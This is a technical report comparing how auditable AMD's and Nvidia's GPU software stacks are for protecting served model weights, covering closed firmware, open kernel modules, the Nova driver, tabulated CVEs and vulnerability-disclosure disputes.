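On 2 April 2024, AMD wrote on X that it would soon be "open sourcing additional portions of our software stack" and releasing more hardware documentation (Tweakers, 2024). AMD gave no dates in the post and didn't name any components. It had also set up a tracker to collect feedback about ROCm on Radeon cards. Tweakers noted that the GPU firmware was still closed and had recently drawn criticism.

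Within days, AMD said it was working to release documentation for the MES scheduler firmware around the end of May and would then publish the source code, as Phoronix and Tom's Hardware reported.

AMD has since done a fair amount that fits the broader promise, such as releasing GIM and moving much of ROCm's development into public repositories, but GIM and ROCm are host software, not firmware.

The MES source code would be more useful for a security audit, because on newer GPUs it would let an auditor follow an inference request one stage past the driver. But AMD doesn't appear to have released the code it promised, and it still ships its GPU firmware, including MES, as signed binaries.

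AMD has published some of the code that runs on the PSP in its server CPUs, namely the SEV memory-encryption firmware for Genoa processors. The published code doesn't include the PSP's fixed boot code and contains no information about the trusted applications on a GPU. Linux-firmware also has a licence file for AMD's SEV firmware, so an auditor may find official SEV binaries there, which would be easier than extracting them from BIOS updates.

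AMD's SEV release shows that the company can publish source for security-critical PSP firmware while keeping the signing key private. A similar release for MEC or the XGMI application would let outsiders look for flaws without letting them run modified versions. AMD may have other reasons to withhold the source, such as code licensed from other companies or details of future hardware, but it doesn't need to withhold it to protect the signature check.

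### The Radeon RX 7000 update of autumn 2026

In early October 2026, the card maker Sapphire released new firmware for eight models in AMD's Radeon RX 7000 series of gaming cards. According to Comptoir du Hardware's *Les Radeon RX 7000 reçoivent des mises à jour de sécurité* (2026), Sapphire said that it and AMD had identified a security problem, but did not say what the problem was. A few days later, the German site ComputerBase noticed that Gigabyte was also offering updates. Gigabyte's notes referred to AMD notice AMD-SN-6023, but AMD's security site had no page with that number.

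AMD said on 12 October that it was releasing the fixes before the public announcement to give customers time to update. It recommended installing them as soon as each card maker made them available and said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws. Tom's Hardware quotes the statement in *ASRock quietly rolls out new firmware after disastrous previous update*.

Holding back details until people have had time to update is normal practice, and AMD's reasoning is sound, but this works best when everyone can get the update quickly, and here not everyone could. On the day of AMD's statement, ComputerBase found nothing equivalent from ASUS, PowerColor or XFX, and Comptoir du Hardware reported no change by 20 October. Gigabyte hadn't covered all its cards either. One owner of an RX 7900 XTX asked Gigabyte support for the fixed firmware. According to messages he posted on Reddit, Gigabyte replied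 that his card was out of warranty and suggested the driver page or a local repair shop.

ASRock followed on 29 October with version 1.0.5 for ten models. Two days later, Windows Forum's *ASRock RX 7000 vBIOS 1.0.5 Update* (2026) pointed out that ASRock hadn't confirmed that its files contained AMD's fix. The timing made it likely that they did, but customers had no way to check.

Some cards then stopped working. TecnoAndroid's *ASRock Radeon RX 7900 XTX* describes computers that restarted during the update and could not complete their start-up checks until the owner removed the card. The reports concerned only the top two models, the RX 7900 XT and XTX. Some owners had followed ASRock's advice to uninstall the old graphics drivers first. One workaround needed a second graphics card, according to PurePC's *ASRock wycofuje pobieranie vBIOS-u 1.0.5 dla Radeonów RX 7900 XT* (2026). Other owners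 recovered their cards with an external programmer, a device that writes directly to the flash chip.

ASRock removed version 1.0.5 from its download page, though IT之家's *华擎更新 ASRVBFlash 显卡刷写工具，修复 AMD RX 7900 XT / XTX 变砖问题* reported that people could still get the file by FTP. On 6 November, ASRock released version 1.0.6 without a changelog. Olšan's *ASRock „potvrdil“ problém s aktualizací BIOSu, která rozbila grafiky Radeon* noted that the cause of the failures is unknown because ASRock made no comment.

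It isn't even clear whether 1.0.5 was a version of the firmware or of ASRVBFlash, the program that writes the firmware to the card. Tom's Hardware and PurePC treat it as the firmware version, while IT之家 and TweakPC's *ASRock ersetzt BIOS-Tool nach Ausfällen von RX-7900-Grafikkarten* (2026) treat it as the program version. If the program was at fault, the firmware inside may have been fine, and version 1.0.6 could contain the same firmware with a better installer. Anyone with the source code, or even a proper changelog, could have settled this in a few minutes.

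AMD doesn't appear to have published technical details by mid-November, so owners didn't know which processor on the GPU had the flaw or whether an attacker would need administrator rights to use it. They had to weigh that unknown risk against a small chance of disabling their card. Those who recovered a card by going back to the older firmware probably brought the flaw back too, and had no way to test for it.

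These were gaming cards, and none of the reports mention AMD's Instinct GPUs. A company that serves a model on thousands of Instinct GPUs would get better support than a customer with one Radeon, and perhaps a private briefing. It could also try an update on a few machines before installing it everywhere, which would probably have caught ASRock's failures. This trial would show whether the GPUs still start and run the model correctly, but not whether the update closed the flaw or what else it changed.

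## Nvidia's open kernel modules, closed firmware and closed CUDA libraries

Nvidia also ships signed GPU firmware without source code, and its firmware does more of the driver's work than AMD's. AMD's open kernel driver allocates GPU memory and sets up queues itself. Nvidia runs a large part of its driver as closed code on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU.

### What Nvidia opened, and when

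In May 2022, Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules with its R515 driver, under MIT and GPL licences that let anyone modify and redistribute it. Nvidia considered the code ready for production on data-centre GPUs of its Turing and Ampere generations, but only "alpha-quality" on gaming and workstation cards. The open modules don't support GPUs older than Turing, which lack the GPU System Processor (GSP) that the modules need.

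Armstrong (2024), in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, announced that Nvidia's installers would select the open modules by default from version R560. According to Nvidia's current driver manual, Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open modules, and so does confidential computing. Anyone who serves a model on these GPUs is therefore running a kernel driver whose source an auditor can read.

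An operator can tell which set is loaded by checking the module's licence in Linux, which is "NVIDIA" for the closed set and "Dual MIT/GPL" for the open one. This helps catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the module was built from the published source, because anyone who compiles a module can put any licence in it.

The change affected only the kernel modules. According to the manual, the user-space components are identical with either set of modules. When asked in 2022 whether it would publish CUDA's source, Nvidia said that the user-mode software "remains closed source".

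### Two halves of one driver

Nvidia calls the core of its driver the Resource Manager, or RM. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia as saying that it has split the RM into a part that runs on the host CPU (CPU-RM) and a part that runs on the GSP (GSP-RM). The open kernel module contains CPU-RM, while GSP-RM comes as a binary file in the same driver package.

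According to Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the GSP initializes and manages the GPU, work that the driver traditionally did on the CPU. Nvidia gives performance as a reason for the move, since a processor inside the GPU can access the hardware's internals with less delay.

The two halves communicate by remote procedure call (RPC), in which one processor sends a message that makes another run a function and return the result. The kernel module writes a command into a queue in host memory and advances a pointer. GSP-RM reads the command, carries it out and writes the result into another queue. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) recorded this traffic on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and decoded 1,588 types of command using definitions from Nvidia's software development kit. An auditor can use such a list to see what the kernel module can request, but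 would have to reverse-engineer the GSP-RM binary to find out what it does in response.

Only Nvidia can supply a working GSP-RM. On the H100, the kernel module loads two firmware files into host memory, GSP-RM and a smaller loader for it. The kernel module then sends a message to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts before the driver and has already checked its own firmware. The message contains the loader's address, hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP verifies the loader and starts it, and the loader copies GSP-RM into GPU memory, verifies it and runs it. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the same order.

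The driver supplies the public keys in that message. The FSP presumably compares them with a value fixed in the chip, because otherwise an attacker could sign altered firmware with a new private key and send the matching public key.

### Allocating the weight block on an Nvidia GPU

The 117-megabyte block of weights from the earlier example takes a partly similar path on an Nvidia GPU. PyTorch requests memory from the CUDA runtime, which calls the CUDA driver library. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) reports that the driver library handles most requests itself and uses the kernel only for operations that need the operating system's privileges, such as mapping memory.

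Allocating memory does need those privileges, so the library passes the request to the open kernel module in a system call. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper about memory attacks on Nvidia GPUs, says the module allocates the GPU's page tables, maps the program's GPU addresses to physical memory and isolates processes from one another. An auditor can follow these steps in the source, much as in amdkfd, and look for a code path that maps one program's pages into another program's tables.

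The GSP then does part of the work. The kernel module uses RPC to send GSP-RM the details of a program's address space and command queues, which the firmware needs before it can configure the hardware for them. An auditor can see from the source which fields the module sends and how it handles the reply, but not whether GSP-RM applied the right page tables to the right program.

With confidential computing on, even small writes go through the firmware. The kernel module can normally reach GPU memory through a window on the PCIe bus, but the GPU blocks that window in this mode. The module has to encrypt its data, leave it in a shared buffer and call the GSP-RM firmware to copy it into GPU memory. Gu and colleagues counted 3,941 such writes and 453 reads during the life of one virtual machine. They timed transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes. Those sizes suit the driver's own records, such as page-table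 entries, better than model weights.

Reads matter more for keeping weights secret. In a read, GSP-RM takes data from protected GPU memory, encrypts it and sends it to the host at the kernel module's request. The firmware must therefore be able to read GPU memory. The hardware might limit the firmware's access to certain regions, but Nvidia hasn't published the specifications that would let an outsider check.

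Once the allocation is complete, the kernel module returns control to the CUDA driver library, and the library can start to copy the weights.

### Did Nvidia just move the driver into firmware?

When Nvidia changed its default in 2024, the news article *The next Nvidia driver makes even more GPUs “open”* raised the common objection that Nvidia had moved most of its proprietary functions into a closed firmware file.

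The technical blog threedots.ovh measured the first open release in May 2022 and found that the core of the closed kernel module took up 44 megabytes and the core of the open one 6.3. The GSP firmware was 39 megabytes. About 38 megabytes therefore seem to have moved from the kernel module into the firmware on the GPU.

The match is partly a coincidence. The closed module also supports GPUs older than Turing and includes firmware for the GPU's other processors, so some of its 44 megabytes is unrelated to the GSP. The GSP firmware is also mostly data. According to the file's table of contents, as printed by threedots.ovh, it contains about 29 megabytes of writable data for the resource manager and about 9.7 megabytes of the resource manager's executable code.

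threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021) listed a 34-megabyte firmware file almost a year before Nvidia opened any of its code. In May 2022 the closed module could still run without the firmware, so it must have contained its own version of the same resource manager functions, to run on the CPU. It is therefore not quite accurate to say that Nvidia "moved" these functions into the firmware. Nvidia published only the module that depends on the firmware. If it had published the CPU version, auditors could have read the resource manager in full.

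But the objection is right about the result. As threedots.ovh points out, offloading let Nvidia take closed code out of the host's kernel without having to publish it. The firmware has 9.7 megabytes of code, more than the entire core of the open module, though the comparison is rough because the two run on different types of processor.

That still helps, because code in the host's kernel can read all of the host's memory. Code on the GSP can reach host memory only through the GPU's connection to it, which an IOMMU can restrict if the operator turns it on. But the weights in GPU memory are no better protected than before.

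An analyst could try to work from the binary. GSP-RM is an ordinary program file for RISC-V, a processor design with public documentation, and standard tools can list its sections, as threedots.ovh showed. But Nvidia has removed the function names, and the 9.7-megabyte file would contain at least 2.4 million instructions at up to four bytes each. A new driver release can change any of them.

The firmware has probably grown since. A package index at sunsite.dk lists the GSP firmware for driver version 580.142 at about 75 megabytes. Some of that may be duplication, because Nvidia now ships separate files named after particular architectures, while in 2022 one file covered several generations of GPU.

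### Closed libraries inside the serving process

A serving program on Nvidia GPUs usually loads several closed components:

- The CUDA driver library turns CUDA calls into commands for the hardware.
- The compiler back end, ptxas, turns PTX, an intermediate language for GPU programs, into machine code for one type of GPU.
- cuBLAS multiplies matrices.
- cuDNN provides other neural-network operations, such as attention.

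The compiler can run ahead of time on another machine. The other three run inside the serving process, so they share its memory, including the decrypted weights.

A back door in one of these libraries could read the weights with the serving program's permissions and send them over the network connection the program uses for its replies. It wouldn't have to break any protection, because the kernel module's checks don't apply between a program and its own libraries. An attacker who exploits a bug in a library likewise gains access to everything the process can reach.

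AMD's equivalent libraries have the same access, but an auditor can read their source code and an operator can compile them. With Nvidia's libraries, the owner has to trust the binaries or restrict the serving process in ways that don't depend on them, such as strictly controlling its outgoing traffic.

Nvidia has opened some of its user-space software. It publishes the source of NCCL, the counterpart of AMD's RCCL. CUTLASS, a collection of building blocks for matrix multiplication, and TensorRT-LLM, a framework for serving language models, are also open. Gu and colleagues also list nvTrust, Nvidia's tools for confidential computing.

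An operator could use these to replace a fair part of cuBLAS, for example by compiling multiplication programs from CUTLASS. The process would then contain less closed code. But ptxas would still compile the new programs, so a back door in it could alter them, and the CUDA driver library would still load and start them.

### Reading the commands instead of the library

An outsider can examine the closed libraries indirectly by modifying the open kernel module to record what the driver library sends to the GPU. Yan and colleagues did this to study performance.

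As on AMD's GPUs, programs submit work through a ring buffer and a doorbell, without entering the kernel. Nvidia's driver library writes the commands into a separate buffer, and each 8-byte entry in the ring buffer gives the address and length of a block of commands. The library then writes a number to the doorbell. Checking memory at intervals would miss some submissions and read others half-written.

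The library can't write to the doorbell register until the kernel module has mapped it into the library's memory. Yan and colleagues changed the mapping function to give the library a page of ordinary memory instead and set a watchpoint on it. A watchpoint is a CPU feature that interrupts a program when the program accesses a chosen address. When the library writes to the false doorbell, the CPU interrupts it and switches to the modified kernel module.

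The captured number identifies the queue, which Nvidia calls a channel. From the module's records, the authors find the address where the ring buffer starts (GP_BASE) and the position of the next free entry (GP_PUT). The newest entry is then at

GP_BASE + (GP_PUT − 1) × 8

If GP_PUT is 5, for instance, the entry starts 32 bytes into the buffer. The researchers translate its address through the GPU's page tables, read the commands it points to and decode them with header files that Nvidia published with the modules. They then pass the number on to the real doorbell, and the library continues. In one test they recovered the complete list of commands for a 64-megabyte copy.

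An auditor could use the same method as the 117-megabyte block loads to check that the library issues one copy to the expected address and no second copy elsewhere. This would be good evidence about that run, but it would not reveal a back door triggered only by a certain date or input. The method also records only commands to the GPU, so it would miss a library that read the weights from host memory and sent them out over the network.

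This work would have been much harder without the open module, because it required both the module's source and the right to change it. It is probably the clearest case of Nvidia's release helping someone examine the parts Nvidia didn't release.

### Whole versions instead of a history

Nvidia doesn't develop the open modules in public. According to the project's introduction, reproduced in SourceForge's *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module*, the open and closed drivers share one code base, and Nvidia applies "various processing" to this code before publishing it. Outsiders can't see what the processing removes.

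Each release appears as a snapshot of the whole source. In HardenedBSD's *Nvidia Open Gpu Kernel Modules*, a copy of the repository last updated in April 2024, every branch but one ends in a commit whose title is just a version number. The last commit on the remaining branch changed 20_build_bug.yml, which appears to be a bug report form.

Outsiders may send patches. In 2022 Nvidia promised to review them and include those it approved in a later driver, possibly modified, but warned that they might not appear as separate commits. The public history therefore contains hardly any sign of outside changes, and nobody can tell from it how many Nvidia has accepted or how carefully anyone reviewed them.

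This makes every update harder to audit. Debian keeps a comparison between versions 535.247.01 and 535.261.03, whose introductory files date from March and June 2025. It shows all of Nvidia's changes between the two versions in one block. If one of those changes fixed a flaw in the isolation between two programs' memory, the auditor would have to find it among all the others, without a message explaining it or its author's name. By contrast, AMD's December 2025 change to amdkfd's process records had its own entry in the kernel's commit log.

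The open modules also work only with GSP firmware and user-space components from the same release, so an operator who upgrades the kernel module to get one fix must also install new closed firmware and libraries. The licence allows the operator to copy the fix by hand into the older source and keep the rest unchanged, but they first have to find it among the other changes in the snapshot.

Nvidia's installer supplies most of the open kernel module as a precompiled binary, including all the code that doesn't depend on the operating system. An operator who wants to run only code they have compiled must therefore tell the installer to leave out the kernel modules.

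Nvidia said in 2022 that its open kernel modules don't follow the Linux kernel's design conventions and aren't a candidate for inclusion in the kernel. The kernel's graphics maintainers therefore don't review them as they review amdgpu.

### Nova, the planned replacement

Nova, a new open driver for Nvidia GPUs, may solve the problem of development history. Engineers at Red Hat and Nvidia are writing it in the Rust language as part of the Linux kernel, adding code in small pieces so that others can review each one. Phoronix's *The New Rust-Written NVIDIA "NOVA" Driver Submitted Ahead Of Linux 6.15* described the first version as a skeleton of no practical use to ordinary users.

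The driver has grown quickly. Its core had 286 lines of code in Linux 6.15, from May 2025, and 6,872 in a test version of Linux 6.19 that December, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova Update* (2025). By then the driver could start the GSP on the Ampere and Ada generations. In March, Hubbard (2026) proposed support for Hopper and Blackwell in the ninth version of a series of 31 patches. An auditor can also read earlier versions of the series and compare them.

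Nova's developers reported on their progress at the Linux Plumbers Conference, an annual meeting of Linux developers, in Prague in October 2026. ilSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, reports that Nova could start the GSP firmware on GPUs from Turing to Blackwell and had some basic functions working. The long-term aim is to replace Nvidia's open modules. Nova did not yet support CUDA or virtual machines, so nobody can yet use it to serve a model in the usual way.

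The abstract of *Nova*, a talk by Krummrich and Hubbard (2026), describes a driver in several separate parts and explains that Rust's rules help enforce the boundaries between them at compile time. Rust also prevents many of the memory errors that cause security flaws in C, the language of Nvidia's current modules. An auditor could spend less time looking for those errors and more time checking whether the driver gives each program the right access.

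Nova still relies on closed firmware, loading the same signed GSP binaries as Nvidia's own modules. In 2025, a driver of fewer than 7,000 lines could bring up two generations of GPU largely because the firmware was doing, as Phoronix put it, "much of the heavy lifting". The unofficial driver nvdriver also needs Nvidia's closed firmware, which its users must extract from Nvidia's package along with the user-space libraries, according to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*.

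The interface to the firmware is still changing. Krummrich and Hubbard's *Nova GPU & DRM Rust Workshop* (2026), at the same conference, had the design of new firmware calls on its programme. If the developers settle the design in public, outsiders will at least have a better description of what the kernel can request from the GSP.

Nova also has a different interface to applications than the existing modules, so Nvidia will have to adapt its closed driver library before CUDA can run on Nova. Larabel, in *NVIDIA Highlights Their Open-Source vGPU Upstreaming Work Built Atop Nova*, expects Nova to play an important part in Nvidia's official Linux software. For some time, though, operators who serve models will keep using the existing open modules and their snapshots.

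### AMD and Nvidia, layer by layer

The table compares the two stacks from the libraries down to the chip. "Signed" means that the GPU will not run the code without the vendor's signature. Linux can also check signatures on kernel drivers, but the operator can add their own key and use it to sign a modified driver. In the firmware rows, "replaceable" means that the owner can install their own version. Installing another vendor-signed version does not count, because an owner can always do that unless the GPU rejects the version as too old.

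| Layer | AMD: source published? | AMD: signed? | AMD: replaceable by the owner? | Nvidia: source published? | Nvidia: signed? | Nvidia: replaceable by the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics libraries (rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, MIOpen; cuBLAS, cuDNN) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly, with code built from CUTLASS |
| Library for data transfer between GPUs (RCCL; NCCL) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
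| Compiler back end (AMD's LLVM fork; ptxas) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Not with a full equivalent |
| Runtime and user-mode driver (HIP, ROCr; CUDA driver library) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Not for ordinary CUDA programs |
| Kernel driver (amdgpu; Nvidia's open modules) | Yes, change by change | No | Yes | Yes, as whole versions | No | Yes |
| Scheduling and management firmware (MEC, MES, SMU; GSP-RM) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
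| Security processor's firmware (PSP; FSP) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Boot code fixed in the chip | No | No, other checks start from it | No | No | No, other checks start from it | No |

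## Flaws found in each stack, and who found them

AMD's security bulletins list flaws in its GPUs by CVE number, with a short description, the version that fixes each flaw and usually the finder's name. Sorting these flaws by layer gives a rough idea of where AMD's stack is weak and whether outsiders find more flaws in code they can read.

### Twenty-eight flaws in AMD's accelerators

AMD listed nine flaws in its Instinct accelerators in August 2025 (bulletin AMD-SB-6018), six more in February 2026 (AMD-SB-6024) and another 13 in May 2026 (AMD-SB-6027), for a total of 28. This count leaves out the MI25, an old Instinct card that AMD groups with its Radeon products.

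| Where the flaw lies | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | May 2026 | Total | AMD found | Outsiders found | No finder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel driver (open) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| GIM, the virtualization driver (open) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| PSP software, including trusted applications (closed) | 5 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Video and JPEG engines (closed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
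| Power-management firmware (closed) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other firmware and hardware interfaces (closed) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 9 | 6 | 13 | 28 | 20 | 5 | 3 |

The two bulletins from 2026 list 19 flaws, three in open driver code and 16 in firmware or hardware interfaces. AMD found 15 of those 16 itself.

A few placements are judgement calls, because AMD describes each flaw in only a sentence or so. For example, it calls CVE-2022-23826 a race condition in "the graphics interface", which could mean hardware, firmware or even the driver.

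More than half of the flaws are in the PSP, the processor that checks all the other firmware. AMD says that audits of its products uncovered many of these flaws, and it may have audited the PSP more thoroughly than the rest. A vendor that never looked for flaws would list fewer of them, so the PSP's high count doesn't necessarily mean that AMD wrote its software badly.

### Do outsiders look where the source is open?

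Outsiders found four of the five flaws in open code and one of the 23 in closed code. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems that publishing source code brings in outside auditors.

One researcher, Maher Azzouzi, reported three of the four open-code flaws, and someone called "rico65536" from iceswordlab reported the other. The number of flaws found in the open code therefore depends heavily on what Azzouzi chose to work on.

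The bulletins also leave out most of the bugs that AMD's own engineers fix in the kernel driver. Those fixes go into the public kernel log, and the Linux kernel project assigns its own CVE numbers to many of them. The February bulletin lists only one such flaw in its Instinct table, CVE-2025-21940, and labels it "non-AMD". According to its description, "we" found it by fuzzing amdkfd's ioctls, or sending the driver large numbers of malformed requests to see what breaks. AMD names no finder, but "we" are probably its own engineers. If the bulletins included every numbered kernel fix, the driver row would be much longer and outsiders would have found a smaller share of the flaws in it.

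Outsiders also find flaws in AMD's closed drivers. In the August and February bulletins, AMD credits Daniel Jampen and Nicola Stauffer with finding four flaws in its graphics driver and Aobo Wang with finding another. AMD's fixes for all five are in its Windows software, whose source it doesn't publish. Researchers may prefer drivers to firmware partly because any program on an ordinary PC can send requests to a driver.

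The two GIM flaws are better evidence that published source helps. AMD published GIM's code in late April 2025, and its earliest fixes for both flaws, on three Radeon PRO server cards, date from 5 June. The timing is consistent with Azzouzi finding the flaws by reading the published code, but AMD doesn't say whether that is what happened.

Both flaws are also the kind a careful reader of the code can spot. In one, the function that returns diagnostic data could write past the end of its buffer, which might let a local user gain higher privileges on the host. In the other, two simultaneous requests could change the same global variable because the code didn't lock it. AMD rated the first flaw 8.5 out of 10 for severity and the second 2.0.

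A similar count for Nvidia wouldn't be a fair comparison. Nvidia's open modules are not part of the Linux kernel, so there is no public log of small fixes to which the kernel project could assign CVE numbers. A shorter CVE list for Nvidia could just mean that fewer people record the bugs.

### The eight flaws that matter most for weights

Most of the 28 flaws could crash a GPU, corrupt some data or reveal a small amount of it. Eight have the highest rating for confidentiality impact in AMD's severity scores, either for the affected component or for other systems connected to it.

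| CVE | Where | What an attacker might do | Finder | First Instinct fix | Bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-36312 | JPEG engine registers | Read and write the memory of the host and other virtual machines | Not named | Dec 2024 | Aug 2025 |
| 2024-36342 | Linux GPU driver | Run their own code | Azzouzi | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 |
| 2024-36319 | Video decoder firmware | Read and write hardware registers | AMD | Nov 2024 | Feb 2026 |
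| 2023-31313 | Power-management firmware | Run their own code | AMD | Jul 2025 | Feb 2026 |
| 2024-36323 | JPEG engine registers | Read and write another virtual machine's or program's data | AMD | Dec 2024 | May 2026 |
| 2025-54517 | GIM | Gain higher privileges on the host | Azzouzi | Sep 2025 | May 2026 |
| 2022-23817 | PSP operating system | Read and write the memory of the PSP's kernel | Mahdi Braik, Apple | Sep 2025 | May 2026 |
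| 2023-31317 | PSP | Read and write protected memory | AMD | Sep 2025 | May 2026 |

Six of the eight flaws are in parts whose source AMD doesn't publish. Someone auditing all of AMD's open code might have found the two flaws Azzouzi found, but could hardly have found the one in the power-management firmware.

CVE-2024-36312 is probably the worst of these flaws for a weight owner who rents part of a shared server. The JPEG engines have a register that controls which memory they use, and AMD's hardware did not isolate it properly. A malicious virtual machine could write to the register and gain access to physical memory belonging to the host or other tenants. Weights pass through host memory while they load.

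The flaw Azzouzi found in the Linux driver affected the MI210, the MI250 and every MI300-series GPU in the table. A malformed input could overflow a buffer in the driver. An attacker who used the overflow to run code in the driver would have the same access to the weights as the driver, in host memory and on the GPU.

Braik, who works on an Apple team that tests the company's security by attacking it, is the only outsider credited with a flaw in the closed Instinct firmware. An attacker needs a malicious trusted application on the PSP to exploit the flaw. AMD signs trusted applications, so the attacker would probably have to take over a genuine one through another flaw first. In February, AMD disclosed two flaws that might allow this, both in the application that manages links between GPUs. Apple used AMD GPUs in its Macs for years, and AMD doesn't say whether Braik had access to the firmware's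 source code.

It isn't clear whether AMD fixed CVE-2024-36323, the other JPEG flaw, in its open driver or in firmware. The May bulletin lists only ROCm 6.3 as containing the fix, and AMD names ROCm releases as the fix for flaws in both amdkfd and the PSP. An auditor would have to search the driver's late-2024 history for a change to how it handles the JPEG engines.

The dates in the table are also approximate. In its May bulletin, AMD dates ROCm 6.3 to January 2024 in one place and December 2024 in others, and dates version 7.0.1 a day before version 7.0.

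### Fixed long before anyone knew

AMD fixed 27 of the 28 flaws on its Instinct GPUs about three months or more before the bulletin that described them. The longest clear gap is 18 months, for CVE-2023-20548, a flaw in the PSP. AMD fixed it with ROCm 6.2 in August 2024. AMD submitted the description in February 2026, according to NVD's *CVE 2023 20548* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

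Sometimes AMD fixed a flaw before a CVE number was reserved for it. AMD fixed CVE-2026-0428 on the MI300X in December 2024, but GCVE lists the number as reserved in December 2025 and published in May 2026. In other cases, AMD reserved a number long before publishing the flaw. CIRCL shows that AMD reserved CVE-2023-31317 in April 2023, three years before publication.

This order helps operators who install every update promptly, because they have the fix before attackers read about the flaw. But many operators stay on an old version because it works, and until the flaw was disclosed they had no way of knowing they were missing a security fix. Someone who kept an MI300X on ROCm 6.1 throughout 2025, for example, would have learned of CVE-2023-20548 only in February 2026.

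AMD also fixed some flaws on one product long before another. The longest delay, which AMD doesn't explain, was for CVE-2022-23817, the flaw that Braik reported. AMD released a fix for its Radeon PRO W5000 and W6000 workstation cards in May 2022, and for the MI210 and MI250 in September 2025, almost three years and four months later.

How much this mattered depends on when the flaw became public. The bulletin with the Instinct fixes dates from May 2026, but AMD may have described the flaw earlier in a bulletin for other products. If it did so before September 2025, owners of these accelerators were using hardware with a publicly known flaw they couldn't fix.

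The exception is CVE-2024-21950, which lets a privileged attacker read a small amount of memory outside the intended limits in the remote management firmware of the MI300A, MI300X, MI308X and MI325X. AMD plans no fix because the faulty code is "immutable factory locked" boot firmware, so these GPUs will always have the flaw. AMD rates it 1.8 out of 10 and says the firmware holds no GPU data that could be exposed. That seems believable, but nobody outside AMD can check it against source code. According to CIRCL, AMD reserved the CVE number in January 2024, more than two years before owners heard about the flaw.

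AMD has also left flaws unfixed in firmware that it could update. On the Radeon VII and Radeon PRO VII, it plans no fix for CVE-2023-20548 or for one of the flaws in the application that manages links between GPUs, because a fix might make the cards unstable. Owners willing to accept that risk can't install their own fix, because the PSP only accepts firmware that AMD has signed.

### Quarkslab and Nvidia's open modules

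The security company Quarkslab examined Nvidia's open kernel modules in 2025 and found two flaws in how they manage memory.

Nvidia intends the kernel modules' ioctls for its own closed libraries, but the published source includes header files that define the format of each request. Quarkslab used these headers to write programs that send requests straight to the modules, then tested by hand how the modules handled unusual memory requests. Without the headers, the researchers would first have had to work out the formats from Nvidia's binaries.

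CVE-2025-23300 is a null-pointer dereference, in which code follows a pointer that doesn't point to anything. It occurs in nvidia-uvm, the module that gives the CPU and GPU a common view of memory. Nvidia's driver allows a type of memory that doesn't belong to any GPU, but one function was written as if all memory did, so it crashed when it encountered this type.

CVE-2025-23280, in the main nvidia module, is a use-after-free, meaning code keeps using memory after the system has released it. The module keeps a list of operations in progress and stores each entry in temporary memory belonging to the thread that runs the operation. If that thread crashes, the kernel releases the memory, but the entry stays on the list.

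Quarkslab combined the two flaws on a laptop with an Nvidia T550 GPU and driver version 570.86.15. This let a program without administrator rights read and write the kernel's memory and become root, the user with full control of the machine. Quarkslab didn't try to steal a model, but a program with that much access can read anything in host memory, including newly decrypted weights.

A busy inference server would be a harder target than the laptop. Quarkslab expected the attack to fail most of the time on a machine under constant heavy load. Even a successful attempt left most of the driver unusable, so the operator would presumably notice when the model stopped responding.

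Because the modules are open, Quarkslab could also read Nvidia's fix. Nvidia added the missing check and wrote a safer function for the list of operations, but apparently used that function in only one place. Other parts of the driver still call the old one, so another bug that crashes a thread could bring back the use-after-free. Quarkslab didn't test this. Anyone with a later release of the source can check whether Nvidia has replaced the remaining calls.

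### Arguments over when to publish

Quarkslab reported the flaws on 18 June 2025. In July, Nvidia said it couldn't reproduce them, and Quarkslab sent more details and a smaller test program. On 8 August, Nvidia said it would have fixes by mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab to publish nothing until then.

Quarkslab refused to give Nvidia the almost seven months it wanted. Security researchers normally give a vendor 90 days. Quarkslab kept its deadline of 23 September but offered another 30 days if Nvidia explained which products were affected and whether it would release the fix separately from other changes. Nvidia took the extra time, which moved the deadline to 23 October.

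On 9 October, Nvidia released the fixes without telling Quarkslab, and its bulletin credited the company with only one of the two flaws. Nvidia apologised and promised to correct the credit, and Quarkslab published its account five days later. Nvidia took 113 days to release the fixes, and it probably wouldn't have finished three months ahead of its own schedule without the deadline.

AMD has also had a dispute with a researcher. According to Thubron's *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty*, a researcher called MrBruh found that AMD's updater for PC software downloaded programs over an unencrypted connection. He reported this in February 2026, and AMD closed the report as out of scope. After he published his findings, AMD asked him to take them down while it worked on a fix. The whole process took 124 days.

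AMD later changed the terms of its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Researchers now need AMD's written consent to publish, even if AMD has rejected their report. The updater is unrelated to GPU memory, but the new rule could also affect someone who finds a flaw in amdkfd. If AMD rejects the report and withholds consent, the finder must stay silent or break the terms. Some researchers may examine another company's code instead.

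### More flaws in AMD's open code

Between the May bulletin and October 2026, AMD disclosed two more flaws in the open part of its stack.

Maxime Rossi Bellom and Ramtine Tofighi Shirazi of the security company SecMate found CVE-2026-43603 in AMD's Linux kernel driver. According to AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference*, a program's request to clear some graphics memory can, under certain conditions, make the driver follow a null pointer and crash the kernel. AMD rates the flaw 6.9 and expects it only to cause a crash, not to expose data.

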